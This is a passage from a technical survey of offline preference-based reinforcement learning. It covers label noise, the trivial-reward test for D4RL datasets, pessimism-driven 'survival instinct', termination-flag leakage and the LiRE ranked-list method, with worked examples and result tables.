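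Preference labels can be almost useless when the recorded behaviour varies little in quality. An and colleagues left out the kitchen "complete" dataset because its demonstrations are all successful and nearly identical in quality. For locomotion, they chose the medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, which vary most in quality. Preference benchmarks therefore tend to use recordings in which good and bad behaviour are easy to distinguish.

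### Ties, mistakes and different criteria

Kim and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both let human labellers choose "equal" when they could not decide, so a tie in their label sets may mean that the segments are equally good or that the labeller could not tell which was better. Neither set of instructions includes the option to skip a pair. The loss treats every tie as evidence that the summed rewards are equal. For a tie, the loss is 0.81 if the model predicts sums of 3 and 2, compared with a minimum of 0.69 if the predicted sums are equal.

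Labellers also contradict each other. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites a typical disagreement rate of about 25% and realistic error rates of 5 to 38%. These estimates come largely from people comparing texts written by language models, so the rates for robot videos could be quite different.

Two labellers may disagree because they make mistakes or because they value different things. If every pair has a correct answer and each labeller errs independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 25% corresponds to an error rate of about 15% each. If they disagree because they value different things, neither is making an error, and no single reward can satisfy both.

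To measure the effect of wrong labels, Rajaram and colleagues added errors to human-labelled datasets at rates of 10, 20 and 40%. At rates of up to 20%, some existing methods lost up to 73% of their score on particular datasets, while the team's own method kept its performance steady. It pools all the preferred segments and rewards behaviour that resembles the pool, so a single wrong label has less influence. At 40%, every method got worse. The added errors come on top of the labellers' own mistakes, so the version with "0%" errors is not error-free. The added errors are also artificial, whereas real labellers may make the same mistake repeatedly, for instance by always preferring the faster robot.

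Some apparent errors arise because the labeller's criteria differ from the simulator's reward. Suppose one Hopper segment averages 2.5 metres per second over 100 steps and ends with the robot tipping over but still upright, while another averages a steady 2 metres per second. Ignoring the small energy penalty, their returns are 350 and 300, so a scripted teacher picks the first. A person following Kim and colleagues' criteria picks the second, because the robot in the first is about to fall. The fall happens after the clip ends, but it will reduce later reward by far more than 50 points. Kim and colleagues found high rates of disagreement between human and scripted labels on all their tasks. Their examples include a flipped ant and a falling walker that the scripted teacher preferred.

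Human labels can also look better than scripted ones because of the criteria annotators use. In Yuan and colleagues' left-turn task, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 52% for scripted labels and 53% for the true reward. The score counts successful trips, and annotators were told to put reaching the finish and avoiding collisions first. The reward adds up distance, lane choice, time, collisions and several other factors. The crowd labels may have led to better results because their criteria were closer to the score.

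In most of the D4RL experiments, researchers ask people to judge balance and gait but score the policy by the simulator's reward, which in Hopper counts speed, energy use and staying upright. A method that learned exactly what the labellers wanted could score lower because its policy moves more carefully.

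## Testing whether a dataset needs the reward

Preference benchmarks usually evaluate a reward model by the policy that an offline algorithm learns from it. This works only if a bad reward produces a bad policy. On many D4RL datasets, however, an algorithm can score about as well with a reward of zero at every step as with the true reward. A high score on such a dataset is therefore poor evidence that a method learned anything from its labels.

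A similar problem had already come up in online reinforcement learning. Shin and colleagues cite 2020 work that found a reward of +1 or −1 at every step was often enough to imitate a trained policy on standard tasks.

### The trivial-reward test

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, proposed a direct check, and their longer paper of 2023 gives results for 17 D4RL datasets. They trained policies with AWR on three versions of each dataset: one with the true rewards, one with zeros, and one with the dataset's average reward at every step. They averaged over three seeds and also measured a policy that acts at random. If G is the return with the true reward, the *degradation percentage* is

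$$100\% \times \frac{\max(G - \text{best alternative},\ 0)}{G - \text{worst alternative}}$$

where the alternatives are the zero reward, the constant reward and the random policy. The result is 0% if any alternative does at least as well as the true reward. It is 100% if the true reward does better and all three alternatives are equally bad.

On Maze2D's medium maze, the true reward gave a return of 134.6. The best alternative was the random policy, with 44.8, and the worst was the constant reward, with 30.5. The degradation is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86.3%. This makes sense, because the ball in the recorded data travels to random places and only the reward indicates where it should go. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the constant reward gave a higher return than the true reward (1,127.4 versus 1,045.6), so the degradation is 0%.

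| Dataset | True reward | Zero | Constant | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Flow, merge | 160.3 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −48.3 | −49.4 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | −285.8 | 4.6% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
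| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 587.3 | 615.8 | 18.3 | 1.2% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 954.6 | 1,127.4 | 18.3 | 0% |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five datasets for their main experiments: the two Maze2D mazes, Flow merge, the random HalfCheetah data and the "complete" kitchen data. Both Hopper datasets in the table fall far below the threshold, although Kim and colleagues had used them to compare reward models.

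HalfCheetah's medium-replay data show what goes wrong in a comparison. When Shin and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs to label, they put the random policy at 0 and AWR with the true reward at 100. On that scale, the constant reward scores

$$100 \times \frac{3{,}934.7 + 285.8}{4{,}138.2 + 285.8} \approx 95$$

and the zero reward scores 93. The five ways of choosing pairs scored between 94.0 and 100.0, so the weakest did worse than a constant that used no labels at all. Even a reward model that matched the true reward exactly could gain less than five points over the constant. On the medium maze, the same five scored between 44 and 86 while both trivial rewards scored below 0, so differences there can reflect what the reward models learned.

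### Weak points in the results

Some of the zeros in the table reflect a failure of AWR. On HalfCheetah's expert data, its return was only 467.8 with the true reward, which is about 6 on D4RL's usual scale. Because AWR failed to copy the expert, its result gives little information about whether expert data need a reward. BEAR, an older method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, provides better evidence. On the same data, its return was 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with the constant reward.

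The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary; the 2021 version of the paper used 25%. HalfCheetah's random dataset is right at the newer limit, at 19.98% when calculated from the printed returns. AWR trained on this dataset with the true reward earned a return of 11 over 1,000 steps, so the robot hardly moved. Passing the test here therefore shows little more than that AWR learned to waste less energy from the true reward.

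One of the kitchen percentages does not follow from the printed returns. On the "mixed" data, the true reward gave 0.3 and the constant reward gave 0.5, so the degradation should be 0%, but the table lists 16.7%. Rounding to one decimal place cannot explain this, though it could explain the 25% for the "complete" data, where the printed returns for the true and zero rewards are both 0.3. The "complete" dataset's place among the five therefore depends on a difference of less than 0.1 between averages of three runs.

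Shin and colleagues also tested BCQ, BEAR and CQL, but for these they calculated degradation by dividing the drop in return by the absolute value of the true-reward return. This exaggerates small drops when the true-reward return is close to zero. On HalfCheetah's random data, BCQ's return was −0.6 with the true reward and −1.5 with the constant reward, and the table lists a degradation of 133.9%. The formula used for AWR gives 0.3%.

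### How an algorithm can manage without the reward

For AWR there is a simple explanation. AWR imitates each recorded action with a weight of

$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{return that followed} - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where V(s) is the usual return from that state and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, the return and V(s) are both zero and every weight is 1. AWR then becomes behaviour cloning, as Shin and colleagues show, so their zero-reward runs measure how far plain imitation gets.

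Imitation cannot account for everything, though. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that policies trained on wrong rewards could do much better than both the recordings and a clone. The wrong rewards were zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On Hopper's medium data, the recordings average 44.3 on D4RL's normalised scale and a clone scored 53.3. ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm that judges a policy by the least favourable value estimate that fits the data, scored 84.8 with the true reward and between 91.5 and 94.0 with the three wrong ones.

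They trained about 16,000 policies in all, including those for tuning. They tested ATAC, the closely related PSPI, IQL, CQL and Decision Transformer. The main results cover 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 Meta-World robot-arm datasets, with ten seeds each.

#### A grid world

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a five-by-five grid in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. The reward is 1 for the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The dataset has 500 episodes of at most 20 steps. It repeats one episode 100 times, in which the agent takes the best route to the key, and another 400 times, in which the agent walks into the lava. An episode ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there until the 20 steps run out.

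A clone copies the most common action and ends up in the lava, with a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm for small problems, reaches the key and earns 0.92, the best possible return. It does so with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. With a reward of zero everywhere, and leaving aside a small penalty for rarely recorded actions, it works like this:

1. PEVI starts at the last step and works backwards. The 100 episodes at the key are still running at that point, and their final value is 0.
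2. The other 400 recordings stop at the lava. Since no recorded action follows, PEVI gives this situation a value below the worst possible return. Here that is −1.
3. Each earlier step adds a reward of zero. At the place where the two routes part, the turn towards the lava is therefore worth −1 and the turn towards the key is worth 0.
4. PEVI turns towards the key.

Random rewards lead to the same choice because each step adds 0.5 on average and the recordings that reach the key are longer. With reversed rewards, the lava gives a reward of 1, so the value in step 2 must be low enough to outweigh it.

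The result depends on PEVI treating what follows the end of a recording as unknown. If it instead treated the lava as a known end with nothing after it, both routes would be worth 0 under the zero reward. The penalty for rare actions would then favour the lava, which has four times as many recordings.

#### Survival instinct and data bias

Li and colleagues give the *survival instinct*, the pull towards recorded behaviour that comes from pessimism, a precise form. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem

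$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0$$

where the first value is the expected discounted return under whatever reward the dataset contains, right or wrong. The second is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data. A clone has no such long-term constraint. Each action it copies is in the data, but a series of them can still lead to a place where the recordings stop.

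Staying within the data helps only if the data lead to good policies. A dataset has a *positive data bias* if the policies that stay within it and do well on a wrong reward also do well on the true one. For a given class of rewards, the dataset is 1/ε-positively biased if every solution of the problem above has a true return within ε of the best true return. Approximate solutions may do slightly worse.

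The grid world has a *length bias*, a form of positive data bias in which longer recordings are also better ones. Hopper has the same bias because a fall ends the episode. In the medium data, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The recorded episodes last 457 steps on average, while ATAC's zero-reward policy stayed up for 999.7 of the 1,000 possible steps. If the recorded agent had kept going at the same rate for 1,000 steps, it would have scored about 44.3 × 1,000 / 457, or 97. The zero-reward policy scored 94, so it seems to have learned to hop the way the recorded agent did, but without falling.

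Expert recordings have a different positive bias, since an agent that stays within them has to behave roughly like the expert. On the Walker2d and HalfCheetah expert data, all five algorithms reached about expert level with wrong rewards. On the Hopper expert data, IQL and CQL fell short of that level, and CQL scored 0.7 with a reward of zero.

The theory covers ATAC and PSPI but leaves out the practical difficulty of finding a policy that survives. It also assumes that the data cover everything the best policy would do. Li and colleagues think the effect could be useful, because an algorithm trained only on safe recordings should behave safely without an explicit safety rule. But they also warn that relabelling recordings with a different reward cannot easily correct an unwanted bias in them. This is a problem for preference learning when the labellers want something that the recorded agents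 rarely did.

### Where wrong rewards failed

Training with wrong rewards gave much worse results on varied data. Every episode in HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset lasts 1,000 steps, but scores range from 0 to nearly 100, so the data contain many ways to survive. ATAC scored 91.5 on this dataset with the true reward and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones. Hopper's medium-replay data come from many stages of one agent's training, so staying within the data does not guarantee good hopping either.

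The table gives normalised scores on Hopper's medium-replay data. A clone scored 26.7.

| Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| PSPI | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Decision Transformer | 84.0 | not tested | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |

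In the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues also removed every transition in which the robot falls, so those runs differ from the normal ones in both reward and data. The removal has little effect on ATAC and PSPI, but it ruins the policies that IQL and CQL learn even with the true reward. The collapse of IQL and CQL in the wrong-reward runs is therefore not evidence that they need the right reward on this dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that training becomes less stable when no transition is marked as terminal.

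ATAC lost about a third of its score when the reward was zero and more than half when the reward was reversed. This conflicts with the result of Shin and colleagues, who found a degradation of 0% for AWR on the same type of data. The likely reason is that AWR gained little from the true reward, so it had little to lose when the reward was removed. Its return of 1,046 was about a third of the reference expert's, whereas CQL earned 2,484 in the same paper. By the formula used for AWR, CQL's degradation was 21%, just above the threshold.

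HalfCheetah gives a cleaner comparison because its episodes never end early. The table shows the formula's results on the medium-replay data, with the zero reward and the random policy as the only alternatives.

| Algorithm | Degradation in Shin et al. | Degradation in Li et al. |
|---|---|---|
| AWR | 7% | |
| BCQ | 6% | |
| BEAR | 14% | |
| CQL | 96% | 29% |
| Decision Transformer | | 4% |
| IQL | | 17% |
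| PSPI | | 27% |
| ATAC | | 29% |

Whether this dataset needs the reward depends on the algorithm, and for CQL it also seems to depend on the settings. Shin and colleagues used one set of values recommended by CQL's developer. Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and each kind of reward, then kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. For CQL, they chose a pessimism strength α of 0.1 for the true reward and 100 for the zero reward. Strong pessimism keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior, and the zero-reward score of 34.2 was close to the 35.9 of a behavior-cloned policy.

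The wrong-reward policies did benefit from the true reward through this tuning, but only in the choice of settings. The results therefore somewhat overstate what an algorithm can do without any reward. They are still a reasonable baseline for preference papers that also tune in the simulator.

### Estimating the bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues also propose a number for the bias. If J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the returns with the wrong rewards, then

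$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{reversed}}),\ 0\}}$$

With J* set to 100 on the normalised scale, ATAC's lowest score with a wrong reward on Hopper's medium data was 91.5, so the estimated bias is 100 / 8.5, or about 12. On the medium-replay data, the lowest score was 48.1, so the estimate is 100 / 51.9, or about 1.9. On the expert data, all three scores were above 100, so the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite.

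A dataset with a low estimated bias can still be unsuitable for comparing reward models. The estimate uses the lowest score among the wrong rewards, which often comes from the reversed reward, but a benchmark fails if even one trivial reward does well. With CQL on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the reversed reward scored 42.4, which gives a bias of only 1.7. But the zero reward scored 81.2, higher than the true reward's 75.2, so the degradation is 0%.

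The estimate also doesn't account for how much the true reward helps. On HalfCheetah's medium data, ATAC's bias is again about 1.7, but ATAC scored 51.2 with the true reward and 43.1 with zero reward, so a good reward model could add only about eight points. The degradation percentage is the better of the two measures for choosing a preference benchmark.

### Why a constant offset matters

A constant reward may look like no information at all, but in tasks such as Hopper it can teach a policy to stay upright or to fall. Preference labels cannot prevent this, because a constant c added to every step's reward cancels between two segments of k steps with summed rewards R₁ and R₂: (R₁ + kc) − (R₂ + kc) = R₁ − R₂. But when a policy's episode lasts T steps, the offset changes its discounted return by

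$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

which is cT without discounting. If T is the same for every policy, as in HalfCheetah, this adds the same amount to all of them and changes nothing. In Hopper, T depends on when the robot falls.

For example, one Hopper policy moves at 3 metres per second and falls after 300 steps, while another moves at 1 metre per second for all 1,000 steps. Ignoring the small energy penalty, the first earns a reward of 4 per step and the second earns 2.

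| Offset per step | Fast policy, 300 steps | Slow policy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 2,100 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| −3 | 300 | −1,000 |
| −5 | −300 | −3,000 |

The fast policy scores higher with any offset below about −1.14. At −5, every step has a negative reward, so either robot does best by falling immediately. But if both stay upright for 100 steps, the fast segment's total reward is 200 higher in every row, so all four reward models fit the labels equally well.

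The offset therefore comes from details unrelated to the labels, such as the network's starting weights, the range of its last layer or any rescaling before offline RL. A network that can only output positive numbers gives every policy a bonus for keeping the episode going. On a Hopper benchmark, such a network could beat a more accurate model for this reason alone.

The AWR results fit this account. The average reward in Hopper is positive, and AWR did better with the constant reward than with the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. On the random data, it scored 129.8 with the constant reward and 29.1 with the zero reward. On HalfCheetah, where the offset should not matter, AWR did better with the constant reward on three datasets and worse on two. Each result used three seeds, so this evidence is suggestive but not strong.

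### How termination flags reveal the task

The offset has this effect because the *termination flags*, which mark the ends of episodes, remain after the rewards are deleted. At a flagged step, Q-learning leaves future value out of the target. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward of 1, a fall is worth 1 and walking forever is worth 100. With a constant reward of −1, the values are −1 and −100, so falling has the much higher value. The algorithm can therefore identify falls from the flags, and the sign of the constant determines whether it avoids them.

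AWR uses the same information differently. Shin and colleagues point out that if all recordings from a state last equally long, a constant reward gives them equal weights, at least in tasks without randomness. If some end early, a positive constant gives more weight to the longer ones and a negative constant to the shorter ones.

A dataset can still teach a policy to avoid falling after its termination flags are removed. In D4RL, the next state of a terminal transition is a placeholder, so Li and colleagues had to remove the whole transition. The recording then stops just before the fall, and a pessimistic algorithm avoids the state where it stops because no recorded action follows. When ATAC was trained on Hopper's medium data with zero rewards and no termination flags, its policy still stayed upright.

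Terminal flags can also mark success. Li and colleagues changed the Meta-World tasks so that an episode ends when the arm reaches its goal, while failed attempts time out after 500 steps. Ending an episode on success has the same effect as letting the arm stay at the goal forever. On the peg insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the reversed reward, compared with 58% for behavior cloning. The flags were not always enough, however. On another insertion task, which uses a hand-like motion, ATAC succeeded 80% of the time with the true reward and only 36% with zero reward. In the original Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias. Two papers that report results on "Meta-World" may therefore differ in how much their data reveal about the task.

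### Later tests and workarounds

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the test on its own datasets with the same three wrong rewards. It argues that data which allow high scores with wrong rewards are unsuitable for preference learning. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) moves most of its evaluation from D4RL to another suite of simulated tasks, explicitly to avoid the survival instinct.

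The effect also depends on the algorithm outside the usual robot tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compares ways of assigning rewards to recordings of a car that must brake for a hidden pedestrian. When the reward labels were zero, the algorithm BPPO trained almost as steadily as before, while IQL and CQL deteriorated much more. The paper attributes this to IQL and CQL passing values back from step to step, which can let errors from the zero labels build up. These results are based on rewards during training, and the paper notes that stable training does not guarantee a better policy.

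Many papers still use D4RL, and without the test their results can be hard to interpret. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares reward models that differ markedly in how well they predict preferences. Across 12 D4RL tasks, with five seeds each, the policies trained with these models were of similar quality. The paper treats this as a known problem, that a more accurate reward model does not reliably produce a better policy. But some of those datasets may also hardly need a reward. Training with zero reward on the same tasks would help separate the two explanations.

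Another option is to examine the reward model directly. Rajaram and colleagues report the correlation between learned and true rewards over the whole dataset, alongside policy scores on D4RL. They argue that this is fair because the labellers' instructions closely match the simulator's reward. The survival instinct does not affect this correlation, since no policy is involved. However, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the correlation either. A model with a correlation of 1 could still make every reward negative, and a Hopper policy trained on it could then learn to fall over because that ends the episode early.

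### The test as a procedure

These results suggest the following way to test a dataset before using it to compare preference methods:

1. Fix the version of the dataset, the offline algorithm and the treatment of terminal transitions. Use the same choices in every run, including those with the true reward.
2. Train on the true reward and compare the result with a clone and with published scores from other algorithms. If the algorithm gains little from the true reward, try another one before blaming the dataset.
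3. Train on zero, on random rewards and on a positive constant. If episodes can end early, add a negative constant to see how much the offset matters.
4. Treat the reversed reward as a separate check of data bias. It is not trivial, because it contains full information about the task with the wrong sign.
5. Tune the trivial-reward runs in the same way as the preference methods. If the preference methods may use the simulator to choose their settings, so may the trivial rewards.
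6. Compute the degradation percentage from the best trivial result, dividing by the gap between the true reward and the worst alternative. Use enough seeds to tell that gap from noise, and look at the returns as well, since 20% of a tiny range means little.
7. Print the trivial-reward scores in the same table as the preference methods, and repeat the test whenever the offline algorithm changes.

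## Tasks and datasets on which the learned reward decides the result

A dataset can separate good reward models from bad ones if an offline algorithm does well on it with the true reward and badly with a trivial one. Many D4RL datasets fail this test, so researchers have looked for replacements. Some replacements pair existing recordings with new tasks, some use the training history of partly trained agents, and some use recordings of agents that explored without a task.

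### What makes a dataset informative

A pessimistic algorithm is designed to stay within the recorded behaviour. If the dataset allows only one way to do that, the reward has little effect on the learned policy. An informative dataset allows many ways, which differ in quality. Li and colleagues conclude that wider coverage improves the best policy an algorithm can learn from the true reward, but can also make the algorithm more sensitive to a wrong one. A preference benchmark needs this sensitivity, even though it is a drawback for a practitioner with a poor reward.

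It also helps to use one dataset for several tasks. An algorithm trained with a reward of zero receives the same data for every task, so apart from chance it learns the same policy each time. If one task is to run forwards and another backwards, that policy must fail at least one of them.

The learned reward can decide the result only if the data is varied and also contains the pieces of a good solution. Without those pieces, even a policy trained with the true reward scores badly, as AWR's did on the random HalfCheetah data.

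Whether the learned reward decides the result depends more on how the data were collected than on the simulator. Researchers have used Meta-World's robot-arm tasks to make datasets on which it does and datasets on which it doesn't. For each task, Li and colleagues recorded 10 attempts by a scripted expert and 100 more with random noise added to its actions. Policies that stay close to such data mostly move towards the goal, and several algorithms tolerated wrong rewards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* instead uses replay data from learning agents. On these data, IQL closed a box in 93% of attempts when trained with the true reward and in 0.5% when trained with a reward of zero. The comparison is imperfect because the termination flags in Li and colleagues' data also marked success.

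Expert recordings can still be useful if most of the other recordings show something else. The same paper describes a second type of dataset with 600 attempts per task:

- 50 by an expert at the task
- 50 by an expert with the objects and goals in other places
- 100 by an expert at a different task
- 200 with random actions
- 200 by a policy that takes the expert's action half the time and a random one otherwise

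Here IQL closed the box in 65% of attempts with the true reward and in 4% with a reward of zero.

### New tasks for old recordings

Shin and colleagues reused some existing recordings but gave the agent a new task. In D4RL's medium maze, they marked a region in the middle that the ball should avoid on its way to the goal. The policy took a longer route around the region after 25 preference labels on pairs chosen because the reward models disagreed on them.

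Another such task uses D4RL's open maze, which has no inner walls. In the recordings, a ball travels between random points, and no recording contains a complete circuit. Policies trained from preference labels learned to circle in either direction, stay near the top, or trace the shape of a 2 or a Z. To produce a counterclockwise circuit, the reward model has to give higher reward for moving left along the top edge and right along the bottom, and the offline algorithm has to stitch together parts of different recordings. A reward for reaching a goal would not express this task, because a circuit has no final position.

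The evidence for both mazes consists of plotted paths. For CartPole, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to it, Shin and colleagues also counted steps. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, each 200 steps long. They changed the simulator to continue an episode after the pole falls or the cart leaves the visible track, so the data contain no early endings that could reveal the task. The table shows how many of the 200 steps displayed each behaviour on average.

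| Wanted behaviour | Random recordings | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning the pole clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The results on the two spinning tasks show that the labels made a difference. The pole turns in at most one direction at any moment, so a single policy's clockwise and counter-clockwise counts cannot add up to more than 200. The two learned policies reached 128 and 190 on their own tasks, a total of 318, which no single policy that ignored the labels could have reached.

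The gap between 128 and 190 is harder to explain. CartPole is symmetric, and the recordings contain almost equal amounts of each direction, so the two tasks should be equally difficult. The gap probably comes from chance in the choice of pairs or in training, which suggests that one trained policy per task is too few for comparing methods.

#### Six participants

Shin and colleagues then asked six people to teach two tasks: reaching a goal in the medium maze and circling counter-clockwise in the open one. For the goal task, each person labelled 100 random pairs. Retraining the reward models to choose each next question was too slow to do while a participant waited, so the researchers collected all the labels first and then used each selection method to pick 15 of them.

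Policies trained with 15 labels from one person had returns between 94 and 123. Training with the true reward gave a return of 134.6, and no trivial reward gave more than 44.8. A few labels from non-experts were therefore enough to teach the task, and the low returns with trivial rewards show that the policies could not have learned it from the recordings alone.

The study gives much weaker evidence about how to choose pairs. When the researchers combined all 600 labels, selection by disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection 122.5. When they used each participant's labels separately, random selection scored higher for four of the six people and averaged 119.8, against 117.3 for selection by disagreement. Shin and colleagues suggest that active selection needs a larger pool to choose from, which fits its better results on the full dataset. All six participants also taught the circling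 behaviour, but the researchers again show those results only in pictures.

### Replay data and ranked lists

The *Listwise* paper introduced new datasets along with its method, LiRE. For each of eight Meta-World tasks, LiRE's developers trained three soft actor-critic agents online with the true reward, stopped when the average success rate was near 50%, and kept everything the agents had recorded, from early failures to later successes. They measured success only every 50,000 steps, so the final rates ranged from 32% to 78%. They made similar datasets for three walking and hopping tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots.

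This remedy means using recordings from online training again, which D4RL was meant to move beyond. They are useful for comparing reward models because they contain behaviour at every level of quality, but they do not resemble logs from a hospital or a factory.

#### How a list produces extra pairs

Most preference datasets use each segment in one pair. The labels then say that A beats B and that C beats D, but nothing about how B compares with C. LiRE spends its labels on placing segments in a ranked list:

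1. It starts the list with one random segment.
2. It draws a new segment and asks the labeller to compare it with one from the middle of the list.
3. If the new segment is better, the search continues in the upper half, and if it is worse, in the lower half. If the two are equal, the new segment joins the other's group.
4. When the segment has a place, LiRE draws the next one. After 100 labels it starts a new list.
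5. It trains the reward model on every pair that each list implies.

A LiRE list made from 100 labels contained about 47 segments on average, which form more than 1,000 pairs. With 500 labels, LiRE gets about 5,700 pairs from 237 segments, while the usual procedure gets 500 pairs from 1,000 segments. LiRE therefore covers less of the recorded behaviour but compares many more pairs of segments.

The derived labels are correct only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Ties must be transitive too, but the scripted teacher's ties are not, because it calls two 25-step segments equal if their returns differ by less than 12.5. Suppose three segments have returns of 100, 110 and 120. If the teacher compares the 110 segment with each of the other two, all three join the same group, and LiRE trains the reward model to treat the 100 and 120 segments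 as equal. The teacher would have preferred the 120 segment if it had compared those two directly.

In LiRE's experiments, doubling this threshold to 25 eliminated the lists' advantage over independent pairs on one task, pressing a button from above (*button-press-topdown*). The standard threshold is 5% of the highest possible return for a segment, and people may not be able to judge differences that small.

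One wrong answer can also produce many wrong pairs, because it sends a segment to the wrong half of the list. Even so, on a lever-pulling task with 30% of the labels wrong, the method did better than independent pairs with no errors. Its lists are slow to build, however, because each question depends on the previous answer and several labellers cannot work on the same list at once.

#### A second change: the score function

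LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley–Terry model with the summed rewards themselves, which it keeps positive:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

Sums of 3 and 2 now give a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.73. Only the ratio matters, so sums of 30 and 20 also give 0.6, whereas the exponential version gives 0.99995.

The linear formula stretches the differences between good segments. Suppose segment B should beat A with probability 0.9, and C should beat B with the same probability. The exponential formula fits this with equal steps between the summed rewards, such as 0, 2.2 and 4.4. The linear formula needs each sum to be nine times the last, such as 0.5, 4.5 and 40.5, so the gap between B and C is nine times the gap between A and B. A policy trained on the linear reward therefore earns much more reward for excellent behaviour than for merely good behaviour.

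#### Results at 500 labels

The table shows success rates in percent with scripted labels, averaged over six seeds. All columns use IQL. "Plain" is a reward model trained on independent pairs.

| Task | Zero reward | Plain | Plain, linear | Lists, exponential | LiRE (lists, linear) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown | 12 | 10 | 37 | 13 | 67 | 88 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 79 | 56 |
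| Box-close | 1 | 10 | 11 | 23 | 52 | 93 |
| Dial-turn | 16 | 50 | 77 | 66 | 79 | 75 |
| Sweep | 0 | 80 | 78 | 83 | 78 | 98 |
| Sweep-into | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 49 | 79 |
| Drawer-open | 26 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Lever-pull | 1 | 51 | 70 | 58 | 96 | 98 |
| Average | 10 | 40 | 54 | 46 | 75 | 86 |

All eight datasets pass the trivial-reward test, with the true reward scoring at least 54 points higher than the zero reward. On both button tasks and on sweep-into, however, the plain model with 500 labels scored no higher than the zero reward.

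A dataset can pass the test and still be no use for ranking methods. Opening the drawer clearly requires a reward, but almost any reward model learns it, and the four versions in the table differ by only two points. A useful dataset also needs a gap in scores between a crude learned reward and a good one.

On button-press-topdown, using the new formula and ranked lists together raises the score from 10 to 67. The formula alone raises it to 37 without any extra labels, while the lists alone raise it to 13. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the new formula, either by itself or together with the lists.

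Even this conclusion depends on how long the reward model trains. The results above use 300 passes over the pairs. With 5,000 passes, the plain model scored 33 on the same task, lists with the exponential formula scored 68, and LiRE scored 77, so the lists account for most of the gain and the linear formula adds little. The three methods averaged 57, 75 and 81 over all eight tasks. One of LiRE's figures may be wrong, since it has exactly the same mean and standard deviation, 77.27 and 13.52, on both button tasks.

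Short training also puts the plain model at a disadvantage. The reward model updates once per batch of 512 pairs, so one pass gives a single update on 500 independent pairs and about eleven on 5,700 pairs from lists. LiRE therefore gets far more updates from the same number of passes. A fairer comparison would train each reward model until its accuracy on unseen pairs stops improving.

LiRE's developers also ran a small test with real labels on a new button-press-topdown dataset. One of them gave 200 labels for each method.

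| Formula | Independent pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 38 | 78 |
| Linear | 43 | 91 |

Here, the lists made the larger difference with either formula. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one labeller, who had helped design the method.

### Exploratory data

ExORL is a collection of recordings from agents that explored DeepMind Control Suite environments without a task. The part most used in this area comes from random network distillation. This exploration method trains one network to predict the output of a fixed, random network and rewards the agent for reaching states where the prediction is poor. Such states are usually unfamiliar, so the agent keeps looking for new ones.

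*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang and colleagues) uses these recordings for 16 tasks in four environments. Each environment has one dataset of 5,000 episodes, all 1,000 steps long, so a method cannot infer the task from when an episode ends. The cheetah dataset is used for running and walking in both directions, and the walker dataset for standing, walking, running and flipping. In Pointmass, a point has to reach the centre of one of four rooms.

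In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) use the same data and 16 tasks to study agents that train without rewards and later receive a reward function for any task. They treat D4RL's medium and medium-expert data as a contrasting case with low coverage.

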